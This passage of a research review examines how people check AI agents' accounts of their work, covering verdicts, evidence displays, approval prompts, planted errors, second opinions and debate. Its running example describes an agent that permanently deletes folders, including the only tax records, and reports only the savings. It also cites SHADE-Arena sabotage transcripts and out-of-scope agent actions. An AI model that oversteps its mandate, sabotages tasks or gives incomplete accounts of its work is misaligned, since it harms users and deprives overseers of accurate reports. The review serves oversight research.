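Withholding a verdict takes people's time. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, every form of help made people slower than no help. Search results alone took longest, and evidence was also slow. Withholding a verdict can also waste information, because an assistant may be a much better judge than the reader. Across all 1,918 sentences, people with help did better than people without it but never better than the assistant alone.

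The strongest evidence for giving verdicts comes from a courthouse task that is more like reviewing an agent's record than fact-checking is. In a default judgment, a court rules for the party that brought a case because the other party never responded. Before granting one in a debt case, staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County have about four minutes to check over a dozen legal requirements against files that average 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that marks each requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and cites quotes from the files. It extracts the quotes first, keeps only those it can find in the original documents, and then writes its verdict from them.

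Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 cases, some with the assistant and some without. Those with it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. The paper's precision and recall figures also allow a rough count of errors caught, for the five requirements that some cases failed:

| | Without the assistant | With verdicts and quotes |
|---|---|---|
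| Defects caught, of 89 | 67 (75%) | 75 (84%) |
| Sound requirements rejected, of 931 | about 128 (14%) | about 70 (8%) |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Here the catch rate rose while the false-alarm rate fell, which is the goal of an interface for checking. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes that unaided students had avoided, but accepted some. They were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though this difference could be due to chance.

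Six of the eight extra catches came from a single requirement, so the rise in the catch rate is less certain than the fall in false alarms. The website also marked any requirement left unfinished after ten minutes as satisfied, which would count against the slower group. No group saw the quotes without the verdicts, so the quotes may explain most of the improvement.

Even so, the difference from the fact-checking results makes sense. The courthouse assistant was right about 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, well above the 74% at which a verdict would begin to help in the experiments by Jain and colleagues. The requirements were also fixed in advance. Checking that a quoted sentence gives the date of a last payment is much quicker than finding the date in 55 pages, and the quote is usually enough to answer the question.

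### From fact-checking to agents' records

A confident verdict probably also sways people who are checking an agent's work. It swayed people checking web facts and word puzzles, and in the study by Irons and colleagues it did so even for answers that combined information from several places, which are harder to check. People who had only the relevant paragraphs leaned towards rejecting those answers. An agent's account combines information from many places, so a verdict may be most persuasive where readers most need to check for themselves.

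The benefit of showing evidence is less certain to carry over to accounts of what agents did. A quote from a website is usually independent of the chatbot it is used to check. An agent's record is partly the agent's own work, so it can share the account's mistakes. A fact-checker who finds the quotes unconvincing can also search the web again, but a web search won't show what was in a folder the agent deleted.

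An assistant that withholds its verdict still decides what to show. If it shows only the dates of last use and the two storage bills, the finance manager never sees the tax records and has no verdict to question. The raters in the DeepMind study could also see the assistant's search queries and the results it had passed over. An evidence-only display for agents' work would need something similar, such as a list of the files the assistant read and the questions it tried to answer.

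The closest test of this question with agents' records is in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. It uses transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test of AI sabotage in which an agent does an ordinary job and may secretly pursue a harmful one as well. People working without help judged 43.8% of the transcripts correctly, and GPT-5-mini judged 57.8% correctly. About two thirds of the transcripts contained successful sabotage, so answering "suspicious" every time would have scored about 67%. Both did worse than that, so neither a verdict from this model nor the raw transcript alone would be a good basis for approving an agent's work. Current models may do much better than GPT-5-mini.

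People and the model made different mistakes, though. People noticed things that resembled familiar frauds, such as manipulation on social media. The model was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations, such as a payment of the wrong amount, where someone has to compare each action with the instructions. A reader given only the evidence would probably miss much of this sabotage, so it helps if the assistant points to suspicious steps. Whenever GPT-5-mini's two candidate answers led people to correct their view of a deceptive transcript, they had first judged the AI's behaviour harmless.

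On the deception transcripts, GPT-5-mini's confidence scores did not help in deciding which verdicts to trust, because a right verdict was about equally likely to have a higher or lower score than a wrong one. Jain and colleagues used such scores to decide which sentences people should check, a method that would not work here.

As a compromise, the assistant could report its doubts, with the evidence for them, but never its approval, since a false approval can lead readers to stop checking. Readers might still come to treat silence as approval, and none of these experiments tested this design.

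## What gets people to open the evidence and check it?

Claim links, drill-down and evidence without a verdict only help readers who look at the evidence, and most don't. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates used nine chatbots and judged how accurate their answers were to questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn. The students hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked on about 12%, the highest rates for any of the chatbots. Average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most of the chatbots.

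The sample is tiny and the chatbots date from July 2025, but the students were explicitly told to judge accuracy, unlike everyday users. Everyday rates are lower. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults. When Google showed an AI-written summary above its search results, people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits, though many of those searches probably needed no checking. By contrast, in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a language model's output and 51% said they do so selectively.

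People also sometimes click on evidence for reasons other than checking it. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) gives an average click-through rate of 5.5% for reports that an AI judge rated high quality and 3.8% for those it rated low quality. If people clicked mainly to test doubtful reports, the low-quality ones should have received more clicks.

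Layout affects how much people skim. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) gave 394 people a chatbot to help them write a short essay on a controversial topic. People whose screens always displayed the source cards hovered over them about 24 to 27 times each, compared with four or five times when the cards stayed hidden until needed. Some of that hovering may just be the cursor crossing a larger target. In every design, people clicked through to the sources less than once each on average, and they did so least often (0.32 times) where hovering opened a preview. For an agent's account, a preview showing the actual log entry might be enough, because the reader would see the evidence without clicking.

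Checking an AI system is usually not the main task of the people who use it at work. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies relevant to advisers such as an airline's chatbot, though few tested such an adviser in real use. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two doubt. Most of this research can therefore show that people accepted a wrong answer, but not whether they never doubted it, doubted it without checking, or checked it and found nothing wrong. General warnings that the AI can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial, such a warning made no difference to how medical students took diagnostic advice from ChatGPT.

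### When a check is worth the effort

One explanation is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. A check is worth making when

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the account hides an error that matters, q is the chance that checking would find it, L is the loss that finding it would prevent, and c is the value of the time the check takes.

Suppose the cleanup had a 2% chance of deleting something the company needs, that recovering it in time would save $20,000, and that the finance manager's time costs $60 an hour. She could follow the link on "saving 18%" to the storage bills, or read the names of the 400 deleted folders. All the numbers are invented:

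| | Open the storage bills | Read the folder names |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious error (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that the check finds it (q) | 1% | 60% |
| Loss avoided (L) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected gain (p × q × L) | $4 | $240 |
| Cost of time (c) | $5 (5 minutes) | $20 (20 minutes) |

She would be right to skip the bills, since they could hardly reveal the missing tax records. She should read the folder names, even though that takes four times as long. But she acts on her own estimate of p, the chance of a serious error, and she will skip the folder names too if she puts it below about 1 in 600. Experience can easily mislead her, because even if the true rate is 2%, there is more than a one-in-three chance that 50 cleanups in a row will go well.

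Her own loss may also be smaller than the company's. If she would bear 5% of it, her expected gain from reading the names is $12, which is less than the $20 her time costs. And if the system has already permanently destroyed the folders, L is close to zero because even a perfect check can't recover them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests checkpoints and rollback so that users can undo mistakes instead of having to catch them all beforehand. For the storage job, that could mean keeping deleted folders for a month.

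*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides the main experimental support for this explanation. Across five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes suggested the wrong one. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The drawn route made people accept fewer wrong exits in the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve alone, but had no reliable effect in small and medium mazes. The same route written as a list of moves ("left, left, up") was no better than the suggestion alone. In another of the experiments, people also accepted fewer wrong exits when they were paid more for correct answers.

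Evidence therefore seems to help when checking it is much easier than redoing the task. A line through a wall is easy to spot, but few entries in an agent's log are that obvious. Evidence that is easier to check can also save time without improving judgment, as it did when Irons and colleagues gave people the relevant paragraphs instead of a whole article. The cost-benefit account also doesn't fully explain why raters still followed an assistant's wrong verdicts when Jain and colleagues offered them bonuses for accuracy.

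### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Designers can also make people think before they see the AI's answer. The founding experiment on this approach, called cognitive forcing, is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. The figures below combine these three forcing designs, which didn't differ significantly from one another:

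| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped people when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must have done worse when the AI was right. They rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), and people who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

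*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) suggests that having people work alone before they use a language model helps only if they have enough time. Some people in the study wrote part of an essay before they could use the model. When they had enough time, this late access made their essays less one-sided than those of people who never had the model. When time was short, they added only 0.68 arguments on average after getting access.

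The finance manager can't practically work out her own answer first, because that would mean doing the cleanup herself. But she could spend a minute writing down what the agent must not delete before she reads its account. She would then have something to look for that the account had not suggested, though this idea still needs testing.

### Making people stop before they approve

Many agents stop and ask for permission before they act. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people without a software background. Each person supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked for permission before every action still allowed about 40% of those seven.

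Another group first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and opening private data, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and about 60% of the out-of-scope actions went ahead, nearly all after someone had approved them. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included. Nothing real was at stake, and some people may have welcomed the extra actions. Even so, the result suggests that requiring people to approve an action doesn't reliably make them check it.

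Repetition probably makes this worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have both described approval fatigue as a core weakness, because users who get used to prompts start approving without looking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If so, an agent that remembers past approvals and stops asking could permanently allow actions that users approved only out of fatigue.

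An interface could require readers to open the record before approving, but they can open it without reading it. Requiring them to answer a question demands more of them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed five pieces of AI writing, each with the plan behind it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before their final judgment, some people had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed, some did both, and the rest only clicked "Proceed".

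People who looked for an assumption missed fewer errors than people who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed reliably from those who only clicked "Proceed". However, in an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question.

Dropouts make the comparison even harder to interpret. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation, so the groups should have started at about the same size. But 60 people finished in the group without a question and only 45 in the assumptions group, so at least a quarter of the assumptions group probably left. If the less patient people left, the group would look more careful than if everyone had stayed. The number of questions can't fully explain the dropouts, since 59 people finished in the group that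 had to answer both.

In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions question and one called it "more annoying than helpful". It was also the least mentally demanding of the three forcing designs. It would therefore be a small burden on users, but this experiment gives little reason to expect that it would make people catch more errors than a plain button.

### Pointing to the riskiest claim

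A reader with ten minutes can check only a few claims, so an interface could suggest where to start. *U-Lens* (2026) describes a system that scores parts of a chatbot's answer by how likely they are to lack factual support and lists the most doubtful first. People interviewed to inform its design wanted this kind of ranking, and they skipped doubts that seemed unimportant or too much work to resolve.

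Such a ranking estimates only p. "Removed 400 unused folders" could get a low score because the record supports it, although it describes the most dangerous action in the account. A better ranking would also reflect the size of the loss and whether anyone could undo it. Ordinary code could do part of this by putting every permanent deletion, payment and outgoing message at the top of the account, whatever the model's confidence.

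Showing uncertainty can also discourage checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw the doubtful words highlighted, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information. The scores for each step made people less likely to open the links or search the web, perhaps because people treated the scores as a substitute for checking. Highlighting doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

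An earlier trial with 400 people, which Blanchard and colleagues summarise, also tested highlighted words, along with a disclaimer and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in some settings, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Some people became more confident after a poor decision, much as people did with the redesigned trace that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. Telling people what kinds of mistake a particular AI tends to make looks more promising. In another study in the review, such descriptions helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. For the finance manager, the description might be "this agent decides whether a folder is needed by checking only when someone last opened it".

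### Planted errors during routine work

The designs described so far affect one decision at a time. Planted errors could affect how people review week after week, because reviewers who know that some accounts contain deliberate mistakes have a reason to check the evidence even when real errors are rare. If 2% of accounts contain a serious error and the company plants one in another 5%, the chance that the next account contains an error rises from 2% to about 7%. Reviewers also have a personal reason to find errors, since the company will know if they miss a planted one.

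Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose planting errors mainly to measure whether staff can still find mistakes without an automated checker. They recommend testing people with and without the checker on cases they haven't seen before, and counting false alarms as well as misses. Nuclear power is a precedent, since American rules require reactor operators to practise handling specified abnormal events every year and pass an annual operating test.

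People who stop checking may also lose the ability to check. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After clinics introduced AI detection, doctors found such a growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed.

With 100 cases that contain errors and 100 that don't, Gan and Gan estimate d' with a standard error of about 0.25, which is enough to reveal a large loss of skill but not a small one. At two minutes per case, a test of this size would take each reviewer more than six and a half hours. If the company instead planted errors in 5% of ordinary accounts, it would need 2,000 accounts to reach 100 errors, so it would have to pool several reviewers' results.

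Planted errors also allow immediate feedback, which ordinary work rarely provides. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people learned after each question whether the AI's advice had been right, and within a few rounds they adjusted how much they relied on it. A system could give reviewers similar feedback by revealing each planted error as soon as they had made their decision. It would have to reveal every one, or someone might act on a false account.

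The planted errors should include omissions as well as false statements. To plant an omission, a company could take an account that correctly reports a problem, such as the loss of the only copy of some data, and delete the sentence that reports it.

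## Does a second, independent account help?

In a contrasting-accounts design, two assistants describe the same run without seeing each other's work, so one might include what the other left out. Neither has a side to argue. The design also differs from showing one model's two most likely answers, which people in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* treated much like a single verdict.

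Software splits both accounts into claims and matches them. Two assistants will rarely use the same words, so it helps to match claims by the part of the record they cite. The display then sorts the claims into three groups. For the storage job it might look like this:

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The agent deleted 400 folders | The agent deleted 400 folders |
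| Contradiction | Nobody had opened them for 90 days | Someone had opened 12 of them within 90 days |
| Only one mentions it | | One folder held the only copy of the tax records |

The finance manager can check both the contradiction and the tax records. The agreement between the assistants is harder to interpret because both may have made the same mistake.

### What makes two accounts independent

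Running the same assistant again adds little. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested AI judges that read agents' records, some of which ended with an invented claim. In one, the agent said it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere else in the record. A judge checked all six steps and concluded that the agent had followed the procedure. When the researchers ran a judge three times on each record and took the majority verdict, it missed 42 invented claims, and in 32 of those cases none of the three runs had flagged a problem.

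*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) lists four conditions for an independent reviewer. The reviewer should not see the conversation that produced the work, remember an earlier round of review, or defer to the author, and it should be a different model. Song tested the last condition on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by fresh copies of the same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a model from another developer found 56.7%.

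The second model may simply have been a better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work, so a weak second assistant may add little even if it is very different from the first.

The assistants should also be instructed to take different routes through the record, because two assistants asked to summarise a run will probably pick the same events. One could start from the user's request and follow the agent's steps forwards. The other could start from what had changed by the end and trace each change back to its cause. In the storage job, the second assistant would begin with the list of deleted folders, which includes the tax folder. This approach still needs testing, and it can't correct errors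 in the record itself, such as wrong dates of last use, because both assistants would repeat them.

### How often both assistants miss the same problem

Suppose each assistant misses 30% of serious problems. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. But some problems are hard for any assistant, so the misses tend to coincide. The share that both miss is then

p² + r × p(1 − p)

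Here p is the share that each assistant misses and r is the correlation between their misses. When r is 1, the assistants miss exactly the same problems and the formula gives p, so the second account adds nothing. When r is 0.5, it gives 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5%:

| Share of problems that | Independent misses (r = 0) | Correlated misses (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| both assistants report | 49% | 59.5% |
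| only one reports | 42% | 21% |
| neither reports | 9% | 19.5% |

When the assistants' misses are correlated, their accounts match more often and so look more reliable, but together they leave out twice as many problems. Suppose one run in ten contains a serious problem and the assistants never raise a false alarm. When one assistant reports nothing wrong, there is a 3.2% chance of a problem. When both report nothing wrong, the chance is 1.0% if their misses are independent and 2.1% if r is 0.5. In the correlated case, a reader who assumed independence would think the second account had removed about two thirds of the remaining risk, but it would have removed only about one third.

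Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, the two assistants in the example would both miss about 17% of problems.

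A panel of k judges with average correlation r is equivalent to about k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes, so these nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99%.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will have a low correlation. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they have no publicly known connection. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

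*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the correlation is probably specific to forecasting, since a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong at once. Still, a person who reads part of the record may be a more independent second reader than another model.

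A company can estimate r for its own assistants by planting errors. If two assistants each miss 30 of 100 planted errors, and 20 of the errors they miss are the same, r is (0.20 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21, or about 0.52.

### Matters that only one assistant mentions

A claim that only one assistant supports is more likely to be a mistake, but hiding all such claims from readers would also hide correct ones. In the 2026 study *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, five models looked for faults in the tests that researchers use to measure AI agents, and the researchers compared their findings with 24 known faults. The best single model found 13. All five together found 20, but only 15 of these were found by at least two models, and 11 by at least three.

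Requiring two models to agree would have discarded a quarter of the faults that the group found. Only GPT-5.4 reported faults in which an AI judge accepts just one way of solving a problem. But if every finding is kept, someone has to sort through more of them, and many may be wrong or trivial. In the finance manager's case, only one assistant would mention the tax records, so the display should put claims that only one assistant makes where she will see them, with links to the record.

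### Second opinions made people more sceptical

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three early experiments on second opinions. In the first, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right about 15 of them. Those who also saw another person's judgment of each review accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones, and their accuracy did not change significantly. They also took longer when the second opinion often disagreed with the AI.

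A second experiment, with 516 people, told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI. The label made no significant difference to how much they relied on the first AI. People in two of the four groups with second opinions were significantly less accurate than people without them.

But many of these second opinions were poor. In one group of the first experiment, they matched the AI's answer on only 30% of reviews. Since the AI was right on 75%, they were right on at most 55% (the 30% where they agreed with it plus the 25% where it was wrong). A more accurate second assistant might help more.

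In the third experiment, people could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. People who choose to ask may differ from those who don't, although the researchers compared them with similar people in the group that couldn't get second opinions.

*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested only cases where two models disagreed. Its 178 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from a model that was wrong on 8 of 20. People who also saw a second model's opposite answer, with the words that supported it, accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the first model's answer and supporting words, but accuracy did not change significantly. People accepted more of the first model's wrong answers when it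 supplied the evidence for both sides than when the opposing evidence came from another model. They seem to have taken a second model's disagreement more seriously than opposing evidence from the first.

### People followed answers that agreed, even when they were wrong

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. The table shows how often people who had first given a different answer switched to the one in the passages, or to the majority answer if the passages disagreed:

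| | Passages (or the majority) were right | Passages (or the majority) were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two passages against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Disagreement made people less likely to follow the majority, but by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. Some people said they chose the passage that seemed more "logical" or "fluent", or that fitted what they already knew. Choosing this way is risky when any assistant can write fluently. Conflicting passages improved people's understanding of the text after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but the benefit appeared with two passages and not with three. The experiment used only one question.

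Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from one, three or five simple AI models, each right 70% of the time. People predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second date. They were more accurate with three advisers than with one on income (about 74% against 71%) and dating (68% against 64%), but not significantly so on reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

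The gains came with a new risk, because people had little protection against a mistake that all the advisers shared. Participants made their own prediction before seeing any advice. In the income task, people whose prediction was right kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, compared with 60% when two of the three were wrong. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Unanimous advice also helped people more when it was right, so following it is partly sensible.

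The experiment most like contrasting accounts is by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. GPT-5.1 judged the prices of used cars three times, from photographs, from technical details, and from both together. All 240 participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate ones agreed. The table shows how people judged the combined verdict:

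| | Separate verdicts agreed, hidden | Agreed, shown | Disagreed, hidden | Disagreed, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 37.5% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 29.2% | 20.0% | 31.2% | 30.6% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Seeing agreement made people accept more verdicts, both right and wrong, and catch a third fewer errors. Seeing disagreement changed almost nothing. Trusting agreement between real assistants would be more justified than it was here, because their agreement would provide some evidence. But both separate verdicts came from the same model, as they might in a low-cost version of contrasting accounts, and people still treated them as confirmation.

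### Two full accounts or only the differences

None of these experiments used records of an agent's work, and there seems to be no published test of contrasting accounts on such records, so the evidence that people catch more errors with a second opinion is weak and indirect. Most of the experiments also asked people to choose between answers without letting them look up which was right, whereas the finance manager could open the record and check whether anyone had used the 12 folders. Kim and colleagues found that people caught more errors when a single explanation contradicted itself, which suggests that a contradiction can help when the reader can resolve it.

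A second full account requires another assistant to read the record and takes more of the reader's time. Suppose each account makes ten claims, of which seven match, one contradicts the other account, and two appear only in that account. At two minutes per claim, checking all 12 distinct points takes 24 minutes, while checking only the five on which the accounts differ takes 10.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate assessments only when they conflict, so that visible agreement wouldn't falsely reassure people. Their participants didn't respond to conflict, though, perhaps because nothing explained what it meant. An interface that shows conflicts should therefore put the relevant entries from the record beside each one. A conflict can also be grounds for an objection. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* argues that a decision about a person is open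 to challenge when equally well-supported models disagree about it, and the same reasoning could apply when two capable assistants disagree about what an agent did.

If the display shows only the differences between two accounts, readers may assume that everything else is settled. To counter this, it could state how many planted problems both assistants have missed, such as "20 of the last 100". A test of the design should compare one account, two full accounts, and one account with a list of differences, all on the same agent runs. Some runs should contain errors that both assistants miss, because a second account could make readers worse at catching those errors.

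## Does it help to have an assistant argue against the agent?

Two assistants that try to be accurate can overlook the same problem, especially in a run where most steps went well. A company could instead tell an assistant to look for what went wrong and argue against the agent. This can take three forms.

A critic reads the account and the record and lists any faults it finds. For the storage job, it might write "the agent never checked whether the deleted folders had copies elsewhere". For a sound job, it could report nothing. An adversarial summary is a full account by an assistant told to make the strongest case that something went wrong, such as "The agent set a 90-day limit that nobody had approved, permanently deleted 400 folders and reported only the savings." In a debate, one assistant argues that the agent did the job properly and another argues that it didn't. They answer each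 other over several rounds, and the finance manager judges the debate.

Most debate experiments also test consultancy, in which a single assistant argues for one answer with no opponent. Researchers usually assign it the wrong answer half the time. An agent's own account puts the reader in a similar position, because it presents one side and nobody argues against it.

### Why an attack might bring out the truth, and why it might not

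Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that the idea depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. A debater claiming that nobody needed the 400 folders has to account for all of them, while its opponent only has to point to the one with the tax records. A debater that expects this reply has a reason not to make the claim.

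An opposing assistant can also help catch careless mistakes. An agent that forgot about backups has nothing to hide, but its opponent still has a reason to look for what it forgot. A critic can help in the same way without exchanging replies with the agent, since finding one fault in finished work is often easier than doing the work. An adversarial summary gives the reader a worst-case account of the agent's work. If a capable assistant has read the whole record and can complain only about an untidy folder name, the work is probably sound.

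The main objection is that the more persuasive side may win even when it is wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that debate rewards models for persuading the judge, which isn't always the same as being honest. A skilled defender could distract the judge from the tax records with correct statements about savings, and a skilled critic could make a routine deletion sound reckless.

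Mathematical proofs that debate exposes wrong claims don't resolve this objection. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the human's judgments in those proofs are correct by definition, while a real person may carry out a check wrongly. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether people can judge such debates.

### Debates about science and technology

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten topics such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it only paid for research that showed they weren't viable. The researchers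 wanted about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief, for example that no supersonic aircraft has ever flown reliably.

Each person chose a statement, gave a confidence score, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Other people questioned a single advocate, also Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for either the true or the false statement. The paper's percentages convert into these counts:

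| | Debate (92 people) | Single advocate (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

Accuracy rose significantly after a debate and didn't rise after a single advocate. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct, and guessing the second time would have raised its accuracy from 41% to about 50%. The gap between the two groups' final scores is small enough to be due to chance, and 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing.

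How often people changed their minds is better evidence. After a debate, people who had been wrong switched about three times as often as people who had been right. After a single advocate, both groups switched at nearly the same rate, which suggests the advocate was about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. The single advocate also raised people's confidence more than the debate did, with no gain in accuracy.

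Debate only partly corrected people who began with the wrong general belief. Their accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%, still worse than guessing. People's confidence after a debate was somewhat informative about whether they were right, unlike their confidence with the combined Magentic-UI interface. Across the debate and discussion experiments, about 61% of people were right after reading the debate, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100.

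The best result came from simulated voting. The researchers took answers they had already collected, formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and weighted each person's vote by their confidence. The groups' accuracy was 45.8% using answers from before the debate and 65.3% using answers from after it. About 61% of individuals were right after a debate, so voting probably added only a few points, and it requires three reviewers instead of one. When participants actually discussed the debate in groups, accuracy didn't improve (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), but confidence rose by about five points.

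Replacing the human judge with a cheaper model didn't work reliably. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance.

### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge whether factual claims about COVID-19 were true. People already had strong opinions on the subject, and half the participants held mainstream views while half held sceptical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the single advocate, and had reference sources to cite. Participants could ask questions between rounds.

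Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 sessions with a single advocate. The starting points were close, so this is a fairer comparison than the one by Carro and colleagues. The benefit was clearest for people with mainstream views, who abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with an advocate. For sceptical people, final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with debate than with an advocate, which could be chance.

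The average for the single advocate hides two large and opposite effects:

| | Advocate argued for the right answer | Advocate argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People right beforehand | 62% | 61% |
| People right afterwards | 84% | 37% |

People therefore over-relied on the advocate. They caught only 37% of its wrong answers, although 61% had been right before it spoke. The finance manager could over-rely in the same way on an agent that defends its own work with nobody to contradict it.

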